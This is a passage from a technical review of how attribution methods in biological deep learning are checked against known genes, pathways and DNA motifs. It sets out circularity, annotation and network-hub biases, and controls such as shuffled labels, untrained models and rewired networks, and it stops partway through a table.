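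This also weakens recall as a measure, because the known markers are not a representative sample of the true ones. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, found that many genes implicated in cancer have received little study, even though cancer is one of the best-studied diseases. These genes differ systematically from the rest. For example, they are more likely to exist only in primates.

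Well-annotated genes may also be unusual. In *Genome-Wide Detection and Analysis of Multifunctional Genes*, Pritykin, Ghersi and Singh (2015) called a gene multifunctional only if it took part in at least two distinct processes, so having several near-identical terms didn't count. The 2,517 human genes that qualified were active in more tissues than other annotated genes, had changed less during evolution and were more often involved in disease. These differences may reflect real biology, or such genes may be easier to study. Either way, a ranking that places them high can match a disease list for reasons unrelated to that disease.

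### Predicting disease genes from annotation counts

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, tested how well a gene's annotations alone could predict what else it does. They gave each gene g a multifunctionality score

$$M(g)=\sum_{i\,:\,g\in G_i}\frac{1}{n_i\,(N-n_i)}$$

where the sum runs over the Gene Ontology groups G_i that contain the gene, n_i is the number of genes in group i and N is the total number of genes. The score is close to a count of the gene's annotations, with more weight for small groups.

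They ranked all the genes once by this score and used that single ranking as the prediction for every group. Over 10,127 Gene Ontology groups, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.90. Gillis and Pavlidis point out that this result is circular, because they built the ranking from the same groups. But the ranking also predicted disease genes from genetic studies, and did slightly better than a machine-learning method that used data on which proteins interact:

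| Disease | Ranking by annotations | Machine learning on protein interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Autism | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The average was 0.76 across 4,069 sets of disease genes from OMIM, a catalogue of inherited disorders. The ranking was the same for every disease and used no patient data.

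An attribution ranking could therefore score 0.75 against a list of Alzheimer's genes without reflecting anything specific to Alzheimer's. Gillis and Pavlidis suggest three explanations: researchers may favour familiar genes when choosing candidates, a link to a disease may bring a gene more annotations, or genes with many functions may really contribute to more diseases. In each case, a good match is weak evidence about one particular disease. A simple way to detect the problem is to check the same ranking against genes for an unrelated disease, as Bakhshayeshi and colleagues did.

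### Significant functions from random input

Bias can also enter when researchers turn a measurement into a gene list. MicroRNAs are short RNA molecules that reduce the activity of other genes. Researchers who find microRNAs that change in a disease often predict which genes those microRNAs target, then run a hypergeometric test on the predicted genes. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* (Bleazard, Lamb and Griffiths-Jones, 2015) tested this procedure on randomly chosen microRNAs.

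The predicted targets of one published list of 39 microRNAs included 10,057 of 15,733 annotated genes. A random draw of that many genes would contain about 209 of the 327 genes involved in ion transport. But 39 random microRNAs targeted 250 of them on average, and the hypergeometric test gives an overlap of 250 a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁷. The test would therefore make a typical random set of microRNAs look strongly associated with ion transport.

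Bleazard and colleagues then reanalysed lists from 22 human and 7 mouse studies, comparing each list with random microRNAs instead of random genes. Only five lists, all human, remained enriched for any function, although every study had reported several enriched functions. When they also counted repeated hits on the same gene, six more lists showed enrichment.

One cause is that some genes have a longer region where microRNAs can bind, and so more binding sites. Attribution studies can have a similar problem when a model's inputs are not genes. For example, if a researcher scores genetic variants and assigns each one to the nearest gene, a long gene has more chances to enter the top-ranked list. The null model should then draw random variants and assign them to genes in the same way.

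### Routes to circular agreement

A match between the attribution scores and the reference set is circular when knowledge in the reference set has influenced the data, the model or the scores, or when the scores and the reference set come from the same data.

Biologists find many markers by comparing gene expression between two groups of samples. If a researcher trains a classifier on similar samples, the model and the marker list will tend to agree because they reflect the same differences. The problem is worst when the model and the list come from the same patients, because they will then share even chance differences. This overlap can easily occur in cancer research, where many studies use the same TCGA data. Circularity matters less for lists that rest on other evidence. Haynes and colleagues compared published disease–gene associations with expression data from more than 41,000 patients,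 and only 19.5% of the associations showed a significant difference in expression. The number of papers about an association was unrelated to the strength of the expression evidence (rank correlation −0.003). Some of these genes, such as BRCA1 in breast cancer, matter because of mutations rather than changes in expression.

Researchers may also use the reference set, or something close to it, to choose the model's inputs. Suppose a laboratory measures only 400 genes, selected for their suspected role in cancer, and 300 of them are on a reference list of 700 cancer genes. A random top 20 would contain 15 known cancer genes on average. The expected number against a background of 20,000 genes is 0.7, so the list would look more than 20 times enriched. Using the correct background of 400 genes removes the false enrichment but leaves little to test, because most of the inputs are on the reference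 list.

Other researchers build known pathways into the model. In a "visible" neural network, each hidden node stands for a gene or pathway, and nodes connect only where a database records a relationship. The highest-scoring pathway node will therefore always have a biological name, even if the training data are pure noise.

The built-in pathways seem to matter less for the scores of the input genes. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) replaced the pathway links in published networks with equally sparse random ones. DeepKEGG, a cancer network, had 21 known tumour genes among its top 100 features with the real pathways and 20 with the random ones. PINNet, an Alzheimer's network, gave significantly higher scores to known Alzheimer's genes in both versions. Recovering known genes is therefore not evidence that a model's built-in pathways are useful.

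The most direct route to circularity is to train a model so that its attributions agree with prior knowledge. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, developed an early method of this kind, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,y}L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{x}\big\lVert \Phi(f,x)-g(M)\big\rVert_1$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error of the model f. In the second, Φ(f, x) is the list of attribution scores for sample x, M contains background facts about each gene, and g is a second, smaller network that uses those facts to predict how important each gene should be. The setting λ determines how heavily the method penalises disagreement between the attribution scores and g's predictions. Both networks learn together, so the prior is a learned rule about which kinds of gene matter rather than a fixed list.

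Weinberger and colleagues used the method to predict levels of amyloid-β, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, from gene expression in 1,742 samples. The background facts included whether a gene was a known regulator of other genes and how strongly it was connected in a gene network. The mean squared error fell from 0.78 to 0.67 with these facts, and was 0.82 with random noise in their place. The standard errors were around 0.14, so the improvement is uncertain, although a test on leukaemia drug response also showed an improvement.

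A training penalty that favors high attribution scores for known regulators or highly connected genes can be a sensible way to improve predictions from limited data. Researchers can't then use those genes to check the scores, because the training has already rewarded the agreement. The scores may still be faithful to the model, since the penalty can also change which genes the model uses.

### Retraining P-NET on control data

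P-NET, one of the best-known visible networks, uses mutations and changes in gene copy number from 1,013 prostate cancer patients to predict whether the cancer has spread. Its nodes represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, and an attribution method called DeepLIFT gives each node an importance score. The published scores came from a single random starting point.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times with different starting weights. Accuracy stayed about the same and many nodes kept similar scores, but others changed considerably. In two of the six layers, the top node of the published network came second in the retrained ones. DTox, a network that predicts toxicity, was much less stable; correlations between runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98.

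They then made all the inputs equally informative. In this artificial dataset, every gene was mutated and had extra copies in every metastatic sample, and was normal in every other sample. Any one gene was enough to classify the samples perfectly, so differences between the nodes' scores had to come from the network's wiring. The scores did differ, and the pattern was consistent across 50 retrained networks. The top nodes scored far higher on the real data than on the artificial data, but many of the others did not.

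In the next control, Esser-Skala and Fortelny shuffled the labels before training. The networks' accuracy on new samples fell to chance, yet the nodes again received consistent scores, on a similar scale to the originals. These scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the original scores, compared with 0.25 in the control with equally informative inputs. Both the original and the shuffled-label scores were highly correlated with the number of nodes feeding into each node, directly or indirectly. P-NET already adjusts for direct connections, but that wasn't enough to remove the bias.

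To correct the scores, they averaged each gene's score over the retrained networks and subtracted its average score in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The gene for the androgen receptor, through which male hormones drive prostate cancer, remained important, as did MDM4, whose role the P-NET team had supported with laboratory experiments. The score of TP53, the gene for the tumour suppressor p53, became negative.

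Esser-Skala and Fortelny argue that these results fit the existing literature, which is itself an appeal to plausibility. A negative corrected score for TP53 also doesn't show that the original network ignored the gene. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise its training samples, and TP53 helps to tell them apart because it is mutated in only some tumours. Subtracting the shuffled-label score may therefore lower a gene's score because the gene varies between patients, as well as because of its position in the network.

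In a further test that relied less on the literature, P-NET was trained separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers, using data from a sequencing panel of just over 400 genes. The raw scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, and correction reduced these correlations to between −0.02 and 0.47. This suggests that much of the similarity came from the wiring the networks shared, although subtracting one set of noisy scores from another would also lower the correlations somewhat.

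### Whether later networks use these controls

In 2023, Esser-Skala and Fortelny looked at 25 biology-inspired models. They found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly, and only one other whose developers had compared its interpretations with those from shuffled labels.

The controls still don't seem to be routine. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a 2025 review of 86 papers, found that 54 compared their models with neural networks that had no built-in biology, but only 22 compared them with other biologically informed ones. Its discussion of robust interpretations centres on work by Esser-Skala and Fortelny and on DeepBINN, whose developers compared pathway rankings across training runs.

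Repeated training is more common in studies designed to test the methods, such as the one by Claborne and colleagues. Caranzano and colleagues ran each network 20 times and recommend comparing every new pathway-based model with a randomised version.

### Cancer hubs in a protein-interaction network

The bias that Esser-Skala and Fortelny found affects the scores of hidden nodes. In a graph neural network, the connections can also affect the scores of the input genes. Several well-known cancer genes are hubs (genes with many neighbours) in networks of interacting proteins.

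In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network on TCGA data to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue. The network linked genes whose proteins interact and had a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. They then examined the neighbourhoods of four cancer genes, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. Each neighbourhood contains between 775 and 2,056 genes, including the cancer gene and its direct partners.

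They used two measures. One is the enrichment ratio, which is the mean attribution inside the neighbourhood divided by the mean outside it. The other is the area under the ROC curve, with the neighbourhood's genes as the markers.

| Method | Enrichment ratio | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4.4–11.2 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Gradient | 2.0–2.8 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.6–2.9 | 0.37–0.39 |
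| GNNExplainer | 0.1–0.3 | 0.35–0.36 |

Integrated gradients had the highest enrichment ratios, while the plain gradient ranked the genes best overall. Higgins and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but integrated gradients had an area under the ROC curve of 0.26, which is much worse than a random ranking. A gene outside the neighbourhood outranks one inside it about three times out of four. The average score inside the neighbourhood is high because a few genes have very large scores. For example, MYC's neighbourhood accounts for 24 of the top 50 genes, where chance predicts about 5, so reporting only the top 50 would have made the method look successful.

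Integrated gradients gave the four cancer genes a score of zero, while their partners scored highly. Higgins and colleagues interpret this as a signature of disease hubs, but it could also come from missing data. If a gene's missing value is recorded as zero and the baseline is also zero, integrated gradients gives that gene a score of zero. The plain gradient doesn't depend on a baseline, and it gave TP53 and ESR1 more than ten times the average score of their neighbourhoods.

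The network's shape alone could produce enrichment, as a simplified model shows. Suppose that in each of three layers, a gene's new value is its own value plus the sum of its neighbours' values, and that the output is the average over all genes. A gene's influence on the output is then proportional to the number of three-step routes that start from it, where each step stays put or moves to a neighbour. A gene in an isolated pair has 8 such routes. A gene whose only neighbour is a hub with ten neighbours has 44, and the hub has 161. If all genes had the same expression, the gene next to the hub would score 5.5 times as much as the gene in the pair, although both have one neighbour and the model has learned nothing about cancer.

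This shows that enrichment of the size Higgins and colleagues found doesn't require a disease signal. It is not an estimate of the effect in breast cancer, because the real network has learned weights, some of which may be negative. Gillis and Pavlidis found a related effect when they predicted gene function from protein interactions. Ranking genes by their number of partners gave an average area under the curve of 0.63, compared with 0.70 for an algorithm that used the whole network.

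Higgins and colleagues only partly tested the influence of network shape. They gave each gene a hub score, which compares the attributions of genes one or two steps away with those of more distant genes. For integrated gradients, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the gene's number of partners. They then combined several attribution methods into a consensus score. They reported that the number of partners explained 2.3% of the variance in the consensus score, compared with 19.6% for integrated gradients.

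However, the rank correlation for the tuned version of the consensus score was 0.79, higher than before. A few extreme values can keep the explained variance low, and TP53 scored over 1,000 while the other three cancer genes scored below 100. The rank correlation is more relevant because the score is meant to rank genes. The test was also partly circular, because the researchers designed the hub score around the pattern they had seen near the four cancer genes, then judged it by how highly it ranked those same genes.

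The study reports no results for models trained on shuffled labels, or for rewired networks in which each gene keeps the same number of partners but has different ones. It therefore can't show how much of the hub enrichment comes from breast cancer and how much from the shape of the network. Higgins and colleagues themselves call for controls matched on the number of partners before drawing conclusions about mechanisms.

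## Comparing with simple rankings, untrained models and rewired networks

A ranking that favours highly expressed genes or network hubs can match a reference set without explaining anything about the model. To check for this, researchers can compare the attribution with a baseline that contains no explanation of the trained model, using the same reference set and measure of overlap.

The simplest comparison is a ranking computed directly from the data, such as genes ordered by expression level, variance or differential expression. Researchers can also apply the same attribution method to an untrained copy of the model with random weights, using the same inputs. If the reference set is a network of links between genes, they can rewire it so that each gene keeps its number of links but has different partners. If the attribution does no better than these alternatives, its match with the reference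 set is not evidence that it shows what the model learned.

### Relevance scores and expression level

Much of the recent evidence comes from single-cell foundation models, large neural networks trained on the RNA of millions of individual cells and then adapted to particular tasks. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) examined two families of these models. Cell2Sentence lists a cell's genes in order of expression and feeds the first 200 or 1,000 names to a language model. scGPT takes up to 1,200 genes and their expression values.

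The team left the models unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the output of the last layer to recognise cell types. They used 61,350 blood cells of 4 types and 22 subtypes, and 61,250 nuclei from brain cells of 7 types. Relevance propagation gave each input gene a score in each cell. They ranked each cell's genes by this score and used average precision to measure how close to the top the marker genes came, then did the same for a ranking by expression level.

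Relevance scores recovered markers far better than expression level did for both families of models, so high expression alone can't explain the match. But expression level is a weak baseline, because the most active genes in a cell include many that every cell needs, and those are poor markers. A ranking by how far each gene's expression exceeds its average across all cells also needs no model and would probably do much better, but the study doesn't report this comparison for cell typing. Such a ranking would have an extra advantage here because the team took candidate markers from public databases and assessed them partly by differential expression in the same cells.

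For blood subtypes, explanations matched the known markers better when the model's prediction was correct. No model made more than five errors on the broader cell types, too few for the same comparison. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that models use the known markers less when they make errors. Some of the difference would probably arise whatever the quality of the explanations, because each one was compared with the markers of the predicted type, and a misclassified cell may express fewer of those markers.

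Relevance also fell mainly on highly expressed genes. When the team divided each cell's 200 most highly expressed genes into ten groups by expression, total relevance declined steadily from the highest group to the lowest, most sharply in the largest Cell2Sentence model. In Cell2Sentence, a gene's expression rank is also its position in the input, so the model may favour these genes because they are informative or because they come early. Most markers also seem to be among the top 200 genes, so this preference would inflate the attribution's result in a comparison with random genes from a longer input.

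A marker can also rank highly without being informative alone. Some subtypes share markers, such as CCL5 and GZMA in CD4 and CD8 effector memory T cells. The team split the relevance of shared markers into a part from those genes alone and a part from their interactions with other genes, and the first part was close to zero. A list of top-ranked markers would not show this dependence on other genes.

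### Gene variance and attention

A simple ranking can also beat the model. scGPT and Geneformer, another single-cell model, are transformers. Their attention weights set how much one gene's internal representation draws on another's, and researchers often interpret a large weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Attention weights are not attributions, because they cover one step of the computation and don't refer to a particular output, but researchers support both by showing that they match known biology.

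Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, tested these links against experiments that reduce the activity of one gene at a time. For each targeted gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention link to it and checked whether the genes whose expression changed came near the top. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for leukaemia cells and retinal cells.

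| Ranking | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in Geneformer | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes' expression | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of each gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, average expression and share of cells with no detected expression, combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |

Attention scores well above the chance level of 0.5, but ranking genes by variance scores much higher. The variance ranking is the same whichever gene the experiment reduces, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It works because a change is easier to detect in some genes than in others. A score above chance is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned gene regulation.

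A weaker ranking can still contain information that a stronger one lacks, so Kendiukhov also tested whether attention improved a prediction from the three gene-level features. Adding attention changed the area under the curve by −0.0004 across 559,720 gene pairs in the leukaemia data and by +0.0001 in the retinal cells. Comparing each changed gene with five unchanged genes that had similar gene-level features reduced the area for attention alone to 0.61 in leukaemia cells and 0.57 in retinal cells.

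The retinal data show how much the choice of baseline matters. Attention clearly beat correlation, so a researcher who compared only those two might have concluded that the model had found regulatory links that correlation misses. The further tests suggest that attention was only a better proxy than correlation for how easily each gene's expression changes.

To check that the test could detect real links, Kendiukhov simulated data with known targets. Adding the pairwise scores raised the area under the curve by between 0.45 and 0.52. The simulation was an easy case because it gave all genes the same variance, which made the main competing predictor useless. With real data, the gene-level features already reached 0.895, so the pairwise scores could add at most 0.105. The simulation shows that the test can detect a large effect, but not how small an effect it could detect in real cells.

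The result also applies only to predicting which genes change. Attention did recover some links in TRRUST, a database of experimentally supported regulatory relationships. For nine regulators with enough known targets, the average area under the curve was 0.654 in the layer chosen in advance, and all nine were above 0.5. The two results are compatible because a gene can change through a long chain of indirect effects, and a direct target may barely change if the cell compensates.

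Kendiukhov then switched off some of Geneformer's attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights, to see whether the heads that best recovered TRRUST links mattered for the perturbation test. Removing the best 50 of the 324 heads lowered the area from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not significant, while removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. Both drops are tiny, and in scGPT, whether the best heads or random heads mattered more varied by tissue. Still, the results provide no evidence that the heads that best recovered TRRUST links were especially important for the perturbation test.

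Newer models may do better against simple methods. *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* describes a test that uses four models' predictions to reconstruct gene networks. Three older models, including Geneformer, were not significantly better than a sparse linear regression trained on untreated cells. The fourth, a 2025 model called STATE, clearly outperformed the regression, with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.462 out of 1.

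### Explanations of untrained models

An untrained model can also produce a ranking that matches known biology. Suppose a model has a single layer whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With a baseline of zero, gene g scores w_g x_g, where w_g is its weight and x_g its expression. Averaged over many such models, its absolute score is

$$E\,|w_g x_g| = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;x_g \approx 0.8\,\sigma\,x_g$$

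The factor in front of x_g is the same for every gene, so the average ranking is the ranking by expression. Any reference set full of highly expressed genes will match this ranking. In a network with built-in connections, an untrained model can also be biased towards hubs, for the reasons Esser-Skala and Fortelny found in P-NET.

*A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* warns that when a model recovers known relationships, researchers present this as evidence that it is biologically plausible, although even untrained networks can produce attribution maps that look meaningful.

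Language models provide a more systematic test. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the features from both received similar scores on an automated measure of interpretability.

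*SAEBench* (2025) found that features from the trained language model Pythia-1B did better than features from a random version on most tests, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. An untrained model is therefore a useful control partly because it shows which measures respond to training.

The same control can distinguish between two biological models that seem to have learned the same thing. *Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models* tested whether a simple classifier could predict which of four age groups a donor belonged to from the internal representations of Geneformer and scGPT. This test measures what information a model contains but doesn't show which genes the model uses.

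| Model | Accuracy with trained weights | Accuracy with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 34.4% | 23.6% |
| scGPT, layer 9 | 27.6% | 27.8% |

Guessing at random would score 25%. Geneformer's information about age came from its training. The classifier found little information about age in scGPT, and it found just as much when the weights were random, so that information must have come from the input data and the architecture. In a separate evaluation of how well models group cells by type, Microsoft found that Geneformer and scGPT sometimes did worse than their untrained versions, or than simply using the 2,000 most variable genes.

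This matters for the cell-typing study, which reports no comparison with an untrained model for that task. Its classifier was trained on top of the foundation model, and such a classifier can learn a lot even from a random network. In *SAEBench*, classifiers trained on the internal activity of the random language model reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained one. If relevance scores recovered the cell markers almost as well with a random foundation model, much of that result would come from the classifier and the expression data.

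Before explaining a model, researchers should also check that it has learned to predict the outcome. Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, trained a graph network with attention on blood RNA from 76 people, 39 of whom had ADHD. Its average area under the curve was 0.624, slightly higher than that of a similar network without attention. But in a matched comparison, its performance was not distinguishable from that of models trained on shuffled diagnoses (p = 0.327). The network's attention-based gene ranking was also negatively correlated with the rankings from SHAP and from shuffling each gene's values. We would learn little about ADHD from finding familiar genes in such a ranking.

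### Rewiring the reference network

A researcher rewires a reference network by swapping the ends of pairs of links. For example, A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B, which leaves each gene with as many incoming and outgoing links as before. After many such swaps, an attribution that only favours hubs will match the rewired network about as well as the real one.

*On the limits of active module identification* (Lazareva, Baumbach and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of control to methods that look for groups of disease genes by combining expression data with a network of interacting proteins. Except for DOMINO, the methods found groups that were no more biologically meaningful with the real network than with random networks that kept each protein's number of partners. Their results mostly reflected which proteins have many partners.

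In Kendiukhov's study, attention recovered TRRUST links with an area under the curve of 0.76, but it also scored 0.69 against rewired versions of the database. The number of links each regulator has therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent improvement over chance (0.5).

### A simulated network with known links

Real regulatory networks are incompletely known, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also built a simulated one. It had 128 genes, each regulated by 10 others chosen at random. A matrix A held the strength and sign of every link, and each experiment pushed one gene up or down. If γ is the push, b the baseline activity and x the average expression of all the genes, expression settles where

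$$A x + b + \gamma = 0$$

The push therefore shifts expression by −A⁻¹γ, which combines direct and indirect effects, so a gene's expression can change a lot even if the gene is not a direct target. Aγ gives only the direct effects on the genes that the pushed gene regulates.

The team simulated 8,192 cells for each of the 128 perturbations and trained a combination of scGPT and STATE to predict the results. The model distinguished the perturbations and captured the direction of the largest changes, but it predicted exact expression levels less accurately than a baseline that always predicts the average perturbed cell.

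For each perturbation, they used relevance propagation to rank the other genes in two ways. Perturbation relevance measures how much the input that specifies the perturbation contributes to each gene's predicted expression. Gene relevance measures how much the perturbed gene's expression in an untreated cell contributes to that prediction. They compared these rankings with two that need no attribution, one based on the change in expression that the model predicts and the other on the change observed in the simulated data.

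With the whole network as the reference set, gene relevance recovered direct links modestly but significantly. It matched the true network better than any of 999 rewired ones, which gives p = 1/1,000, the smallest value possible with 999 rewirings. But it didn't recover whether the perturbation raised or lowered a target. A more direct test of what the model depends on is to mask the perturbed gene and record how the predictions change. This test gave results close to those for the rewired networks.

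Perturbation relevance found the direct links about as well as the model's predicted changes did, and the observed changes did much better than either. A researcher who only wanted to find those links would have had little reason to compute attributions.

### Why the result changed with less knowledge

Biologists rarely know a whole network, so the team repeated the test with only partial knowledge of it. For each perturbation, they took the six genes whose expression changed most and assumed that an analyst knew only which of those six were direct targets. They measured recall, the share of these known targets that appeared in the top 20 of each ranking.

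They used two ordinary random controls. One replaced the known targets with random genes, and the other matched each ranking with the targets of a different perturbation. Every ranking clearly beat both controls, but none recovered the true targets significantly better than the rankings from the rewired networks did.

Suppose, for example, that a ranking puts five of the six most changed genes in its top 20, whether or not they are direct targets.

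| Genes counted as targets | Expected recall in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| True direct targets among the six | 83% |
| Random genes | 16% |
| Targets of an unrelated perturbation | About 16% |
| Other genes from the same six | 83% |

The ranking scores 83% on the true targets because five of the six changed genes are in the top 20. A random gene has a 20 in 127 chance of being there, so the ranking easily beats the random-gene control. It also beats the control that uses another perturbation, because different perturbations change different genes. Beating both controls shows that the ranking finds genes that respond to this perturbation. Rewiring changes which of the responsive genes count as direct targets, so a ranking that can't distinguish direct targets from other responsive genes scores just as well on the rewired targets.

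The test was easier in one respect with the full network. About 10 of the 127 other genes were true targets, and rewiring replaced them with genes from the whole set, many of which barely responded. Direct targets tend to change more than other genes, so a ranking could beat the rewired networks partly by reflecting how strongly genes respond. Limiting the test to the six most changed genes removes most of that advantage.

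The limited test also covers fewer pairs of a perturbation and a gene, at most 768 compared with 16,256 in the full test, so it could miss a small ability to identify direct targets. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't prove that the attributions contain no information about direct targets.

In the limited test, recall rose with training. By the fifth of 20 rounds, both kinds of relevance beat models with random weights, but the model's predicted changes did not. The attributions therefore passed the untrained-model control but failed the rewired-network control on the same task. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned which genes respond to each perturbation but not which ones the perturbed gene regulates directly.

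Attribution was useful here without a reference network. The model's predictions tended to be better for perturbations where a larger share of relevance fell on the perturbation input (rank correlation 0.90, or 0.67 after adjusting for simple properties of the predictions).

### Features chosen because they have annotations

A fair control can't correct for choosing the most interpretable results beforehand. In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the internal activity of Geneformer and scGPT into features. Kendiukhov then switched off one feature at a time, recorded which features in later layers changed, and checked whether each linked pair shared a biological term, such as a pathway.

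In the main Geneformer analysis, Kendiukhov chose 120 features with especially good annotations to switch off. Of the resulting links between annotated features, 52.4% shared a term, compared with 8.5% when he shuffled the terms among the features in each layer. With 20 randomly chosen features, the figure was 21.5% in one draw and 26.3% in another. These links were still more coherent than chance, but Kendiukhov estimates that choosing well-annotated features inflated the apparent coherence about 2.5-fold. He asks researchers who select features this way to report the result for random features too.

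Even the random features came only from those that already met a standard for annotation. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), only 29% to 59% of the features in these two models had any annotation, so neither figure describes a typical feature.

The shuffled comparison may also be too easy to beat, for the same reason as a random network that doesn't preserve the number of links. If there are 1,000 terms and a later feature has 10 of them, an earlier feature with 10 random terms shares at least one with it about 10% of the time. With 60 random terms, that rises to about 45%. Well-annotated features tend to have many terms, but shuffling gives them the term sets of ordinary features. A stricter control would give each feature as many random terms as it originally had.

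Kendiukhov used a more careful baseline when comparing the links with experiments that reduced the activity of individual genes. In retinal cells, the links predicted the direction of change correctly 56.4% of the time, which looks better than a coin toss. But about 85% of the predictions were decreases, and so were most of the observed changes. If p is the share of predicted decreases and q the share of observed ones, unrelated predictions would agree with the data at a rate of

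$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With the actual shares, this gives 56.05%, so the links added only 0.35 percentage points.

Drawing features at random before interpreting them gives a better idea of how much of a model people can understand. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) did this with scGPT and a smaller model, scVI, in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*. They gave an immunologist 20 random features from each model, along with the genes that most affected each feature, and separately ran an enrichment test on the features' gene rankings. Nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or the enrichment test.

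## Checking sequence explanations against known binding sites

Some models take a DNA sequence and predict, for example, whether a certain protein binds it. An attribution method scores each base (letter) in the sequence, and researchers check whether the high-scoring stretches are known protein-binding sites. This check has the same weaknesses as one on a gene list, but chance matches arise in different ways.

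A transcription factor is a protein that turns genes up or down by binding to DNA. Each factor recognises a short recurring pattern called a motif, often around 10 bases long. Motifs are inexact, so databases store each one as a table of how often each letter appears at each position. The main collection of the JASPAR database holds 2,633 such tables, 1,019 of them for vertebrates (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025, *JASPAR 2026*).

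ChIP-seq experiments show which regions of the genome a factor binds, but these regions are a few hundred bases wide. *UniBind* (Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues, 2021) locates the binding site within each region by finding a stretch that matches the factor's motif well and lies close to the point of strongest signal. Its sites are therefore predicted from experimental data rather than observed directly.

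### From base scores to a named motif

A researcher can compare the scores with a mapped site in one sequence at a time, or look for high-scoring patterns that recur across thousands of sequences. The standard tool for the second approach is TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe. It works as follows:

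1. Slide a short window along each sequence and add up the scores inside it.
2. Keep the windows whose totals stand out from a null distribution, which comes either from shuffled sequences or from a curve fitted to the low scores.
3. Group the remaining stretches by similarity and combine each group into one pattern.

A second program, Tomtom, then looks for the pattern in a motif database. It tries every alignment of the pattern with each known motif, records the best score and converts it to a p-value, according to the documentation of *memelite*. A maintained version of TF-MoDISco, *tfmodisco lite*, can run this comparison automatically.

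In the second step, if fewer than 3% of windows pass the threshold, TF-MoDISco by default lowers the threshold until 3% do. The grouping step therefore always receives some stretches, even from a model that has learned nothing, so finding a pattern doesn't prove that the scores rose above noise.

### How chance matches arise

Comparing a pattern with 1,019 vertebrate motifs requires a correction for multiple testing, just as searching a pathway database does. Related factors often have nearly identical motifs, so a match can be ambiguous even after the correction. *DeepVRegulome* (2025) trained a separate model for each factor, and 17 of the models produced the motif of a close relative instead of the factor's own. These results may count as successes, but a researcher who accepts relatives as matches should also accept them when calculating how many matches to expect by chance.

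The list of correct answers can also depend on the methods being tested. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) pooled the patterns found by the competing methods, looked up their closest matches in a database, and kept the matches with support in the literature as the relevant motifs. A motif that every method missed was therefore not on the list and could not count against any of them.

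JASPAR now includes patterns that come from attributions. Ovek Baydar and colleagues trained 1,259 neural networks on ChIP-seq data and used the attribution method DeepLIFT, then TF-MoDISco, to extract 353 patterns for 240 factors. They acknowledge that they validated these patterns by matching them with existing motifs. A study that checks its attributions against this new collection will partly be comparing them with other attributions.

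The most serious source of chance matches is base composition. The factor SP1 binds sequences such as GGGCGG. In a random stretch of 512 bases where all four bases are equally common, this pattern appears 0.25 times on average, counting both strands. The average rises to 0.6 if G and C make up 58% of the bases, and to 1.9 if they make up 70%.

Suppose a model has learned only that bound regions are rich in G and C. A faithful attribution will give high scores to those letters, so the highest-scoring windows will be runs of G and C, and their combined pattern may well resemble SP1's motif. The researcher would then report that the model recognises SP1 sites. To detect this mistake, the researcher can shuffle each sequence while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. If the model still predicts binding for the shuffled sequences, it doesn't need the motif.

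### An audit of five factors

Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 papers and found that most checks were informal. They also carried out a systematic check, using five transcription factors chosen as stress tests. They took bound regions from ENCODE, a public catalogue of functional elements in the genome, and compared them with unbound regions of the same length from the same chromosomes. They took the binding sites from UniBind.

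| Factor | Reason for choosing it | Sequences | Sequences with an annotated site |
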